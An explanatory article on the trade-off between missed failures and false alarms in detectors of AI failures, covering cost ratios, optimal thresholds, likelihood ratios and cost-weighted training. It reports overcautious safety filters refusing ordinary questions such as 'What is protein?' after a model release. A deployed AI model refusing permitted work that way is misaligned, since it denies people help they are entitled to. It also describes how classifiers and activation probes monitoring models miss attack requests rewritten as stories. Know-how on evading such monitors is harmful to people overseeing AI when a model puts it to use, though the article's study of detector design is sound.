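# Missed failures and false alarms in detectors of AI failures: costs, trade-off curves and theoretical limits

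## What are the two errors of a failure detector?

A failure detector is a classifier that raises an alarm when its output indicates that another AI system is failing or will fail. The failure might be a robot hitting an obstacle, a language model giving a wrong answer, or a chatbot giving instructions that its developer wanted it to refuse. The alarm triggers a response, such as stopping the robot, having a person check the answer, or blocking the reply.

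A failure detector can make two kinds of error. A missed failure is one for which the detector raises no alarm in time, and a false alarm is an alarm raised when no failure occurs. Real detectors make both errors. Adjusting a detector to miss fewer failures generally makes it raise more false alarms, so its operator has to choose a balance. A sensible choice depends on how often failures happen and how bad each error is.

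### A drone, an answer checker and a content filter

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) describes a collision predictor for a small drone that flies between obstacles. The predictor is a neural network that takes the four latest depth images from the drone's viewpoint, which arrive 20 times a second, and outputs "failure" or "success". If it outputs "failure", the drone stops and lands. Stopping takes about half a second, so the network has to predict a collision about ten images ahead. The drone crashes if the predictor misses a failure, and lands unnecessarily if it raises a false alarm.

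One common checker for a language model's answers asks the model the same question several times and raises an alarm when the answers disagree. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) studied this method on four models, with three answers to each question. When asked who composed "The Mission", a model answered "various", James Horner and The Doors. The right answer is Ennio Morricone, and the checker correctly raises an alarm because the answers disagree. When asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, a model answered baseball all three times. He plays football, but the checker misses the error because the answers agree. Errors that mostly repeat in this way made up 16% to 77% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the question set, so the same checker can miss far more failures on one model than on another.

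The third detector screens for harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic that checks exchanges between users and its model Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the system misses such help, a user receives dangerous information. If it raises a false alarm, someone with an ordinary question gets a refusal. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes a false alarm soon after the release of Claude Fable 5, when a journalist asked "What is protein?" and the filters switched him to a less capable model.

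### Score, threshold and the four outcomes

Most detectors compute a numerical score for each case and raise an alarm if the score is at or above a fixed threshold. The score need not be a probability. A calibrated probability is a score that matches observed frequency, so 20% of the cases scored 0.2 are failures. Many scores only rank cases from less to more suspicious, which is enough to run an alarm.

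Raising the threshold removes some false alarms, but also some alarms that would have caught a failure. The answer checker in *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) has the same trade-off, but it gives suspect answers low scores and flags those below the threshold, so raising the threshold adds alarms. With the threshold at 0, it flags 56.9% of wrong answers and 29.7% of correct ones. The normal curves that the paper fits to the two sets of scores imply that a threshold of 0.03 would flag about 79% of wrong answers, but also about 54% of correct ones. No threshold makes both numbers good, because the scores of right and wrong answers overlap heavily.

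Each case has one of four outcomes: a failure with an alarm, a failure without one, a non-failure with an alarm, or a non-failure without one. The table below shows the number of each for a hypothetical detector and 1,000 cases, 50 of which are failures.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No failure | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The basic rates all follow from these counts:

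- Prevalence, written π, is the share of all cases that are failures: 50/1,000 = 5%.
- The miss rate, or false-negative rate (FNR), is the share of all failures that the detector misses: 10/50 = 20%. Its complement, 80%, is the detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR).
- The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate (FPR), is the share of all non-failures that trigger an alarm: 95/950 = 10%.
- Alarm precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of alarms that are true failures: 40/135, or about 30%.

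Neither error rate means much alone, because a detector can get a miss rate of zero by always raising an alarm, or a false-alarm rate of zero by never raising one. *BenHalluEval* (2026), a test of how well language models spot false answers in Bengali, therefore runs every model on a set of correct answers and a separate set of false ones, and averages the two error rates. A model that says "false" to everything then has an average error rate of 50%, no better than guessing.

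Both rates also depend on which cases are counted, so any quoted false-alarm rate reflects a choice of harmless cases. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested small classifiers that read the internal activations of Google's Gemini model to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. The classifier they selected for further work raised false alarms on 0.7% of short everyday requests, but on 6.71% of harmless security questions that superficially resemble an attack. It missed 8.58% of short, plainly worded attack requests and 42.46% of attack requests that another model had rewritten as stories.

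### Share of all cases or share of failures

The 10 missed failures in the table are 20% of the failures and 1% of the cases. Both figures are correct, and they answer different questions. The 1% is a joint probability: the chance that a case is a failure *and* goes without an alarm. The 20% is a conditional rate: the chance of no alarm *given* a failure. Farid and colleagues write the first as p with the subscript 0∩1 and the second with the subscript 0|1, where 0 before the sign stands for "no alarm" and 1 after it for "failure". Prevalence links the two:

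P(missed failure) = π × FNR = 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

P(false alarm) = (1 − π) × FPR = 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095

Added together, these give the total error, 10.5% of all cases.

The difference matters most when someone offers a guarantee. Suppose a supplier guarantees that the detector will miss a failure in at most 5% of all cases. If the prevalence of failures is 5%, a detector that never raises an alarm meets that guarantee. Its total error is also 5%, less than half that of the detector in the table, which catches four failures in five. A limit on the miss rate would rule out the silent detector, because its miss rate is 100%.

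Conditional rates also have the advantage that they can stay the same when prevalence changes. If failures became twice as common but were otherwise of the same kind, the detector in the table would still miss 20% of them, while its joint probability of a miss would double to 2%. Alarm precision also changes with prevalence, sometimes by a lot. The answer checker in *Correctness Is a Direction* has a precision of 85.2% at threshold 0, on a test where three in four answers are wrong. With the same two error rates and a prevalence of 5%, its precision would be about 9%.

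Published figures do not always make clear whether they are shares of all cases or only of the safe or the failed ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flags 0.05% of production traffic, which is a share of all exchanges and includes any correct alarms. As long as harmful exchanges are rare, this figure gives a useful upper limit on the false alarm rate, but it cannot be used to calculate a miss rate. The two kinds of figure can differ widely in small samples. In one of the drone's hardware tests, two false alarms in 15 trials are 13% of all trials but a third of the six that would have ended safely, and six trials are too few to estimate a rate precisely.

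### Errors over a whole episode

The table treats each case as one decision, but a drone's flight involves hundreds, because the predictor gives a new output for each image. Farid and colleagues therefore count errors per flight, giving each flight one verdict and one true label. If the flight ends in a collision, an alarm at any step before the collision makes it a detection, and no alarm makes it a miss. If the flight succeeds, an alarm at any step makes it a false alarm. Counting per flight also helps the statistical analysis, because separate flights in independently drawn surroundings don't depend on one another, while successive images within a flight do.

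Counting this way raises the false-alarm rate. If a successful ten-second flight has 200 images, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Neighbouring images look alike, so errors tend to cluster and the real figure would normally be lower, but a per-image rate that looks negligible can still cause false alarms in a good share of flights. Counting this way also lowers the miss rate, because the detector gets many chances to notice a coming failure.

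Text has the same structure. The Anthropic system gives a score at every token (a word or part of a word), while the label, harmful or harmless, applies to the whole exchange. One stray high score could cause a long, harmless conversation to be flagged, so Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over a sliding window of neighbouring tokens when they train the classifier. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors of unsupported claims in scientific peer reviews and measures performance both per sentence and per review, and a rate from one level cannot be used as the rate for the other.

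An episode also needs a deadline for the alarm. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) study robot arms that follow spoken-style instructions, and count an alarm as early only if it comes at or before the failure time. They set that time at the first point where a mistake becomes apparent or, if none does, where a human operator would take over. An ordinary detection rate also counts later alarms, so it is always at least as high as the early detection rate. Even an early alarm may be useless if the response takes time. For example, a warning one camera image before the failure doesn't help a drone that needs ten images to stop.

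The true label can be hard to get. Once an alarm has stopped a flight, nobody knows whether the drone would have crashed. Farid and colleagues therefore ran the trial again with the predictor switched off. There may be no such experiment for conversations. Anthropic also has Claude assess its own conversations for possible harm, and Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that this catches 78% of the harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That implies a miss rate of 22% relative to the other classifier. The figure excludes harmful conversations that both miss, so the true miss rate could well be higher.

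### What each error costs

Whether a detector's error rates are good enough depends on the cost ratio, r, which is the cost of one missed failure divided by the cost of one false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, r is 20. Measured in false alarms, the errors in the table cost 10r + 95. Switching the detector off would cost 50r, because all 50 failures would be missed. The detector is therefore worth running only if r is above 95/40, or about 2.4. Raising an alarm on every case would cost 950, which is less than the cost of the detector's errors if r is above 85.5.

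For robots, a miss usually does much more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm might make a drone land needlessly and waste a flight, while a miss can lead to a crash that destroys the drone or hurts someone. Farid and colleagues therefore regard a low miss rate as generally more important in safety-critical settings, even if false alarms increase. Similarly, Podolinsky and colleagues call the false-alarm rate an operational metric, because false alarms make the robot's operators intervene needlessly, and the detection rate a safety metric, because misses let the damage happen.

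A filter on ordinary traffic may need to put avoiding false alarms first, even where a single miss is much worse than a single refusal, because harmless requests are so numerous. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the filter has a false-alarm rate of 1%. For every harmful request it could stop, it refuses about 100 harmless ones. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false refusal (r = 50), those refusals do twice as much harm as the filter can prevent. For reasons like this, Google DeepMind gave false alarms on everyday requests more weight than misses when it set the thresholds of its Gemini probes. An earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers raised refusals on harmless queries by 0.38%, which Anthropic said frustrated users, and Cunningham and colleagues write that the refusal rate limited how far the company could deploy that system.

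Developers have to choose how strict to make each filter. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, whose hacking abilities it considered dangerous, it accepted many false alarms. Users saw a notice from the model, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026), that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe, routine work. Users complained about blocked questions on mitochondria and cancer research, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Anthropic later retrained the biology classifier to flag many fewer benign requests, then verified that it still generally flagged harmful ones.

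## Which alarm rule is best when the two errors have different costs?

If a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to raise an alarm whenever the probability of failure, given what the detector observes, is at least 1/(1 + r). This threshold is 5% when a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, and 50% when the two errors are equally bad.

The rule comes from comparing two expected costs. Let p stand for P(failure | observation), the probability of failure given the observation, and measure costs in false alarms. An alarm is a mistake only if no failure was coming, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Raising no alarm is a mistake only if a failure was coming, so its expected cost is p × r. The alarm is at least as cheap when

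1 − p ≤ p × r, which is the same as p ≥ 1/(1 + r).

Choosing the option with the lower expected cost in each case also minimizes the average cost over all cases, so no other rule based on the same observations can do better. The formula leaves out prevalence because p already reflects it. The same suspicious camera image gives a lower p for a drone that rarely crashes than for one that crashes often.

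The derivation assumes one decision per case. A drone's collision predictor makes a new decision with each image, so the choice is between raising an alarm now and possibly raising one later. If a later alarm would still leave time to stop, waiting may be better even when p is above the threshold.

### When correct decisions also cost something

So far, correct decisions have cost nothing. But a drone that lands just in time to avoid a crash has still lost its flight. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the threshold for any set of costs for the four outcomes. The rule keeps its form if r is the extra cost of getting a failure wrong divided by the extra cost of getting a non-failure wrong:

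r = (cost of a miss − cost of a correct alarm) / (cost of a false alarm − cost of correctly raising no alarm).

Suppose a crash is as bad as 20 lost flights, and every landing, needed or not, loses one flight. A miss then costs 19 flights more than a correct alarm, and a false alarm costs one flight more than correctly raising no alarm, so r is 19 and the threshold is 5%. Elkan requires both differences to be positive. If a false alarm cost no more than correctly raising no alarm, the detector might as well raise an alarm every time.

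Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. In his example, a data set of German loan applicants assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. But refusing any applicant leaves the bank with the same money, and lending to a good customer earns a profit. Measured from the same baseline, any refusal costs 0, a good loan costs −1 and a default still costs 5. By our calculation, the mistake changes the total costs but not the decision rule, since both versions give r = 5 and refuse a loan when the chance of default is at least one in six. Elkan compares four applicants, one for each outcome, with four who all get loans and repay them. The true difference in total cost is 8, but the faulty costs give 6. An operator deciding whether a detector is worth its price therefore needs consistent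 costs, even if the threshold would be right without them.

The cost ratio can also vary between cases. Elkan describes a bank that screens card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. With these figures, the bank should refuse a payment when the chance of fraud is at least 40% for a $10 payment, 15% for a $100 payment and 2% for a $10,000 payment. It can therefore be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, a checker for a language model's answers could use a lower threshold for a question about a drug dose than for one about a film composer.

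### Chow's rule for rejecting uncertain answers

An early version of this rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) looked for the best design of a machine that can reject a character instead of guessing, and gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes the best rejection rule and how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) summarises the rule: the machine rejects whenever the probability of the most likely answer is below a threshold, which depends on the relative costs of an error and a rejection.

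If a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the system should reject its best answer when the chance that it is wrong is at least c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes this as a threshold of 1 − c on the chance that the answer is right.

A rejection is an alarm about the system's own answer, and Chow's rule is the 1/(1 + r) rule written with different symbols. A rejection costs c whether or not the answer was wrong, just as the drone loses a flight every time it lands. A miss therefore costs 1 − c more than a correct alarm, and a false alarm costs c more than accepting a correct answer. The ratio of these two differences is r = (1 − c)/c, so the threshold 1/(1 + r) equals c.

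*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of a threshold the probability falls. With c = 0.2, the system answers if the probability that its answer is correct is above 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A detector's probabilities can therefore be wrong over most of their range without changing any decision, as long as every case falls on the correct side of the threshold.

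### A problem where the fewest errors means no alarms

Farid and colleagues use a toy problem to show what happens when a detector minimises plain error, the share of all cases it gets wrong. The detector receives a number o but not a noise term ε. Both are uniform on [−1, 1], so every value in that range is equally likely. A failure occurs when o + ε ≥ 1.

If o is negative, ε can't be large enough to cause a failure. If o is 0.6, a failure needs ε to be at least 0.4, which happens 30% of the time. The probability of failure is o/2 for any o between 0 and 1. Half of all cases have a negative o and never fail, and the other half fail 25% of the time on average, so the prevalence is 12.5%.

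Minimising the plain error rate means treating the two errors as equally bad, so r is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The probability of failure reaches 50% only when o is exactly 1, which practically never happens. The best rule is therefore never to raise an alarm. This rule misses every failure, so it is wrong in 12.5% of cases. More data wouldn't help, because this is the best rule even for someone who knows all the probabilities exactly.

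Farid and colleagues conclude that minimising plain error biases a detector towards the more common class. It does so here, where the rule raises no alarms because no observation makes a failure more likely than not. Rarity alone isn't enough to cause this. If the detector could see ε as well as o, it would know exactly which cases were failures, and minimising plain error would catch all of them at the same prevalence of 12.5%.

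A threshold of 50% is also a common default in software. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, says that the library's classifiers apply this threshold to predicted probabilities by default and that it is most likely not the best choice for a given task.

### The toy problem with unequal costs

The calculations that follow are our own extension of the toy problem. With a cost ratio of r, the detector should raise an alarm when o/2 ≥ 1/(1 + r), or in other words when

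o ≥ t, where t = 2/(1 + r).

This holds for any r of at least 1. For a smaller r, t is above 1 and the detector never raises an alarm.

Both error rates follow from t. The probability of failure rises in a straight line from o = 0, so the share of failures with o below t is the area of a small triangle divided by the area of a larger one with the same shape. The miss rate is therefore t². For the false-alarm rate, note that o is at least t in a share (1 − t)/2 of all cases. On average, those cases end without a failure with probability (3 − t)/4. Multiplying the two gives the probability of a false alarm, and dividing by 7/8, the share of non-failures, gives the rate:

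miss rate = t²

false-alarm rate = (1 − t)(3 − t)/7.

The table shows the results for four cost ratios. The last column gives the number of extra false alarms for each extra failure caught, compared with the row above.

| Cost ratio r | Alarm if P(failure) is at least | t | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Alarm precision | Extra false alarms per extra failure caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
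| 1 | 50% | 1 | 100% | 0% | no alarms | – |
| 3 | 25% | 0.5 | 25% | 17.9% | 37.5% | 1.7 |
| 7 | 12.5% | 0.25 | 6.3% | 29.5% | 31.3% | 4.3 |
| 19 | 5% | 0.1 | 1% | 37.3% | 27.5% | 10.4 |

Each further reduction in the miss rate adds more false alarms per failure caught than the last. Raising r from 1 to 3 catches three quarters of all failures, with 1.7 false alarms for each. Raising it from 7 to 19 catches only another 5%, with 10.4 false alarms for each. The ratio worsens because the detector raises alarms on the most suspicious cases first, so lowering the threshold adds cases that are less and less likely to be failures. To catch the last 1%, it would have to raise an alarm whenever o is at least 0. That would add 39 false alarms for each extra failure caught and bring the false-alarm rate to 42.9%.

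At the best threshold, catching one more failure adds exactly r false alarms. With r = 7, for example, the borderline cases have o = 0.25 and fail one time in eight, so alarms on them bring seven false alarms for every failure caught. A lower threshold would add false alarms that outweigh the extra failures caught, and a higher one would miss failures that were worth catching.

A detector that follows this rule can make many more errors than one that never raises an alarm. With 800 cases, 100 of them failures, and r equal to 19, a detector that never raises an alarm makes 100 errors, all misses, which cost as much as 1,900 false alarms. The best rule makes 262 errors, but 261 are false alarms, so the total cost is only that of 280 false alarms.

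The table also shows that alarm precision, the share of alarms that are correct, differs from the threshold. With r = 19, the detector raises an alarm when the chance of failure reaches 5%, but 27.5% of its alarms are correct because most are for cases well above the threshold. If only 5% of its alarms were correct, they would on average do as much harm as good. The alarms least likely to be correct would then do more harm than good, unless every alarm had exactly a 5% chance of being correct.

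Operators rarely know r exactly, but misjudging it moderately has a limited effect on the expected cost here. If the true ratio is 7, setting the threshold for a ratio of 14 raises the expected cost 4% above its minimum, and setting it for 3.5 raises it 12%. Never raising an alarm would have nearly three times the expected cost of the best rule. These figures are specific to the toy problem, but whenever the expected cost varies smoothly with the threshold, it changes little near its minimum.

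### The likelihood ratio and the slope of the curve

The rule has a second form that separates the evidence in an observation from the prevalence of failures. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how often it occurs among failures divided by how often it occurs among non-failures. By Bayes' rule, the odds of failure after the observation are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio:

p/(1 − p) = π/(1 − π) × likelihood ratio.

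The condition p ≥ 1/(1 + r) means that these odds are at least 1/r. The detector should therefore raise an alarm when

likelihood ratio ≥ (1 − π)/(πr).

In the toy problem, (1 − π)/π is 7, so the threshold on the likelihood ratio is 7/r. The ratio is 7o/(2 − o), which reaches 7 only at o = 1, so there are again no alarms for r = 1.

This form makes it easy to correct for a change in prevalence. Elkan proves how a probability should change when failures become more or less common but failures and non-failures each look the same to the detector as before. Suppose a detector gives a case a 20% chance of failure in a test where half of all cases fail. The odds of failure are 1 to 4, and the likelihood ratio is the same because half of the test cases fail. If only 12.5% of cases fail in actual use, the same observation gives odds of 1 to 28, or a 3.4% chance. With r = 7, the detector should raise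 an alarm for this case in the test but not in actual use.

The likelihood ratio is also the slope of the trade-off curve when the false-alarm rate is on the horizontal axis and the detection rate is on the vertical axis. Lowering the threshold slightly adds alarms on a group of borderline cases. The detection rate rises by the share of all failures that fall in this group, and the false-alarm rate rises by the share of all non-failures that do. The first increase divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. At the best operating point, the slope of the curve is therefore (1 − π)/(πr). If the miss rate is on the vertical axis instead, the slope has the opposite sign.

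Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, reach the same slope from the expected cost, which in units of one false alarm is

expected cost per case = πr × FNR + (1 − π) × FPR.

All operating points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with slope (1 − π)/(πr). Lines closer to the top left have lower costs, so the best operating point is where the curve touches the line furthest in that direction that it can reach. In one example, non-failures outnumber failures by five to one. If the errors cost the same, the slope is 5, and the best detector is a cautious one with few false alarms. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5, and the best point is much further to the right. In the toy problem, the slope falls from 7 at r = 1 to 1 at r = 7 and 0.37 at r = 19.

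Some operators would rather set a maximum false-alarm rate than a cost ratio, and catch as many failures as that limit allows. Provost and Fawcett call this the Neyman–Pearson criterion. It leads to the same set of rules, so a limit on false alarms implies a cost ratio. For example, an operator of the toy detector who allows a false-alarm rate of 17.9% sets t = 0.5, and so acts as if a miss were as bad as three false alarms. If missing a crash seems far worse than that, the limit is too strict.

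The slope also helps when a detector's scores aren't calibrated. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) criticises Chow's rule for needing exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. It describes a theoretically equivalent method that uses the trade-off curve to choose the thresholds with the lowest total cost. Elkan similarly recommends finding a suitable threshold by experiment for naive Bayes classifiers, a simple type that tends to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

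The toy problem shows what can go wrong when the score isn't a calibrated probability. Suppose the detector's score is o² when o is positive and 0 when it is negative. This score still ranks the possible failures perfectly well. But for r = 7, the formula gives a threshold of 0.125, and using that threshold on the score produces a miss rate of 12.5%, twice what it should be. A threshold of 0.0625 on the same score gives the best rule.

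### Weights on errors and weights on rates

The cost ratio is a weight on errors: each miss counts r times as much as each false alarm. Another common approach is to put weights on the two rates and minimise

(1 − λ) × FNR + λ × FPR,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The two approaches are easy to confuse, because a single error changes the two rates by different amounts. Among 800 cases of the toy problem, one miss adds 1/100 to the miss rate, while one false alarm adds only 1/700 to the false-alarm rate. Comparing the weighted rates with the expected cost gives the conversion:

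r = (1 − λ)(1 − π)/(λπ).

In the toy problem, equal weights on the two error rates (λ = 1/2) correspond to r = 7 and a threshold of 12.5%, which is the same as the prevalence. Equal weights always put the threshold at the prevalence, so the detector should raise an alarm whenever a failure is at least as likely as in an average case. Plain error is the special case λ = 1 − π, which is 0.875 here and gives the miss rate a weight of only 0.125.

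Farid and colleagues use both kinds of weight. They first illustrate weights on errors, with 0.7 for a miss and 0.3 for a false alarm. They then switch to weights on rates, for which they later prove a guarantee. The training loss they derive converts these to weights on errors by dividing each weight by an estimate of how common the corresponding class is. In the toy problem, using 0.7 and 0.3 as weights on errors gives r = 2.3, a miss rate of 36% and a false-alarm rate of 13.7%. Using them as weights on rates gives r = 16.3, a miss rate of 1.3% and a false-alarm rate of 36.5%.

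Prevalence is easy to leave out. Provost and Fawcett first present a formula for cost on a test set that multiplies each error rate by the cost of that error but omits how common failures are. They write that most published work on cost-sensitive classification ranked classifiers with an equation of this kind. Their later formula for expected cost includes prevalence. In the toy problem with r = 7, using the first formula would make the detector act as if r were 49. Its false-alarm rate would be 40.6% instead of 29.5%, and its true expected cost would be 14% above the minimum.

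If the weights on the two error rates are fixed, the cost ratio they imply changes with the prevalence of failures. Farid and colleagues' drone fails in 25.3% of flights when obstacles are placed randomly, and in 51.4% when extra obstacles are hidden behind others. Equal weights on the rates would make a miss about as bad as three false alarms in the first setting, but slightly less bad than one in the second. A crash does the same damage in both, so an operator who cares about damage should fix the cost ratio r and work out λ from it.

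Weights on rates are more useful when the prevalence of failures in the data is artificial, as in a test set deliberately filled with them. The best threshold on the likelihood ratio is then λ/(1 − λ), which doesn't depend on prevalence, so the detector keeps the same two error rates whatever the mix of cases. *Optimal Binary Classification* interprets a weighted average of the two rates as a classifier's error under a subjective probability distribution. Here, that means plain error in an imagined population where a share 1 − λ of the cases are failures, so choosing λ = 1/2 amounts to assuming that half of all cases are failures.

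### A graph that looks like a trade-off curve

Farid and colleagues plot the two error rates of their toy problem against each other as the failure threshold c varies from −1 to 1, where a failure means o + ε ≥ c. The example above has c = 1. Each point gives the error rates of the rule that minimises plain error for that c, which is to raise an alarm when o ≥ c. The points belong to different problems, with a failure prevalence of 87.5% at c = −1, 50% at c = 0 and 12.5% at c = 1, so they don't form the trade-off curve of a single detector. An operator can't move along the curve by adjusting a detector, because moving along it changes what counts as a failure.

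Reading the graph as a set of options for one detector gives the wrong trade-off between misses and false alarms. The graph pairs a miss rate of 6.3% with a false-alarm rate of about 66%. On the true trade-off curve for c = 1, the same miss rate comes with a false-alarm rate of 29.5%.

Varying c changes how hard failures and successes are to tell apart as well as their proportions, although Farid and colleagues write that it changes only the proportions. Every failure has a positive o when c = 1, but a quarter of failures have a negative o when c = 0. If failures and non-failures in the c = 1 problem became equally common and nothing else changed, the rule with the lowest plain error would miss 6.3% of failures and have a false-alarm rate of 29.5%. At c = 0, where they are also equally common, both rates are 25%.

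The graph supports the paper's argument that plain error is a poor measure of how well a detector finds failures. At c = 0, the rule with the lowest plain error is wrong in 25% of all cases and catches 75% of failures. At c = 1, the rule with the lowest plain error is wrong in only 12.5% of cases but catches no failures.

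## Does weighting errors in training do the same as moving the threshold?

An operator who wants fewer misses can lower the threshold of a finished detector. A developer can instead give missed failures extra weight during training, as Farid and colleagues do with their drone's collision predictor. Both methods produce the same alarms if the model can learn the true probability of failure for every observation. If the model is too simple for that, the extra weight also changes which cases the detector rates as most suspicious. In large neural networks that fit their training data perfectly, the extra weight may have almost no lasting effect, but moving the threshold still works.

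### The same alarms from an ideal model

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. If the model gives a case a probability of failure q, the loss is −log q when the case fails and −log(1 − q) when it doesn't. A weight ω multiplies the loss on every failure. For an observation that leads to failure with probability p, the average loss is then

−ωp log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

This is lowest when

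q/(1 − q) = ω × p/(1 − p),

so an ideal model learns odds that are ω times the true odds. Its output reaches 0.5 when these odds reach 1, which happens at p = 1/(1 + ω). With ω equal to the cost ratio r, this is the best threshold from the previous section.

In the toy problem with r = 7, an observation of o = 0.25 leads to failure one time in eight, so the true odds of failure are 1 to 7. A weight of 7 turns these into even odds, and the model outputs exactly 0.5, just enough for an alarm. At o = 0.1 the true odds are 1 to 19, the weighted odds are 7 to 19, and the output is 27%, so there is no alarm. An unweighted model with its threshold at 12.5% makes the same decision for every value of o.

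Changing the training data can have the same effect as weighting errors. Including each failure seven times gives the same average loss as a weight of 7. So does keeping a random seventh of the non-failures, if there is enough data to spare.

An operator shouldn't apply the full correction both in training and at the threshold. A training weight of 7 combined with a threshold of 12.5% makes the toy detector act as if r were 49, just as leaving prevalence out of the cost formula did in the previous section.

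### Simple models learn a different boundary

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. Moving the threshold shifts the boundary between alarm and no alarm but keeps its direction. Retraining with errors weighted differently can also change the coefficients and so turn the boundary.

*Considering Cost Asymmetry in Learning Classifiers* (Bach, Heckerman and Horvitz, 2006) gives a formula for the coefficients of a linear classifier that minimises squared error. We apply it to our own example, a detector with two independent, normally distributed sensor readings, each averaging 0 for non-failures and 3 for failures. The first reading has a standard deviation of 1 among non-failures and 2 among failures, and the second has a standard deviation of 2 among non-failures and 1 among failures. The training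 data contain equal numbers of failures and non-failures.

The classifier gives both readings the same coefficient when trained without a weight. A weight of 9 on failures makes the second reading's coefficient 2.8 times the first's, because the second reading varies less among failures and so is better at catching nearly all of them. The table compares the two classifiers with their thresholds set to meet the same target.

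| | No weight | Weight of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate at a miss rate of 1% | 36% | 28% |
| Miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 1% | 36% | 71% |

The unweighted classifier can't combine a 1% miss rate with a 28% false-alarm rate at any threshold. But the weighted classifier is much worse when an operator needs few false alarms, so the two trade-off curves cross. If each reading had the same spread among failures as among non-failures, weighting wouldn't rotate the boundary, and moving the threshold would work just as well.

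### The best training weight may not be the cost ratio

Bach and colleagues show that setting the weight equal to the cost ratio often isn't best for a linear classifier. The real cost of a case depends only on whether the detector gets it right, but training minimises a smooth substitute that also depends on how far the case is from the boundary. Squared error even penalises cases that are on the correct side but far from it. A model flexible enough to represent the best rule can still find it by minimising the substitute, but a linear model usually can't represent that rule, and the substitute may then lead to the wrong compromise.

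Bach and colleagues analyse this for unlimited data, with failures and non-failures that each follow a mixture of normal distributions. They conclude that when one error costs far more than the other, the training weight should almost always be less extreme than the cost ratio. For some distributions, a classifier trained with a very extreme weight does worse than one that always gives the same answer. When the costs are less unequal, the best weight can be more extreme than the cost ratio.

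They also ran experiments on 11 data sets, with linear support vector machines (classifiers that look for a boundary with a wide margin on both sides) and 1,000 cost ratios. The simplest method used the cost ratio as the weight and left the threshold alone. They compared it with tuning only the threshold and with tuning both the threshold and the weight. On the three data sets where tuning helped most often, tuning only the threshold gave significantly lower costs than the simplest method at 40% to 91% of the cost ratios. Tuning both did so at 49% to 97%.

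Tuning the weight as well gave an extra benefit, but less often. Tuning both beat tuning the threshold alone on eight of the 11 data sets, at between 4% and 26% of the cost ratios. It did significantly worse on only one data set, at 5% of the ratios.

Some individual gaps were large. At one cost ratio on Twonorm, an artificial data set, the average cost was 37 with the simplest method and about 1.5 with either kind of tuning. On another data set, where one error cost 11 times as much as the other, the best training weight was 1, which means no weighting. Using that weight lowered the cost from 10.8 to 9.6, a difference smaller than the spread in the results. Bach and colleagues chose these examples because they had the largest gaps, and they report finding no general rule for choosing the best weight.

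### Large networks can make the weight irrelevant

A weight on errors matters in a simple model because the model has to get some training cases wrong, and the weight influences which ones. A large neural network can often get every training case right, so there may be no training errors for the weight to influence.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other, and trained for 1,000 passes through the data. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but by the end there was no clear relation. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on the label of a test image, with each weighting represented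 by a majority vote of nine networks. Networks with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the vote removes some random variation. Still, they suggest that even a huge change in weighting affected the labels no more than a change in the random starting point.

The weight still had little effect when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels at random. They did this to address the objection that a photograph of a cat is always a cat, so a perfect classifier would give the same answers whatever the weight. Even with the flipped labels, the network fit all its training data.

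The effect of weighting can take a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers usually train BERT on a new task for three or four passes through the data. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs it labeled paraphrases took over 100 passes to settle. A detector trained briefly may therefore respond to its weight, but how strongly depends on when training stops.

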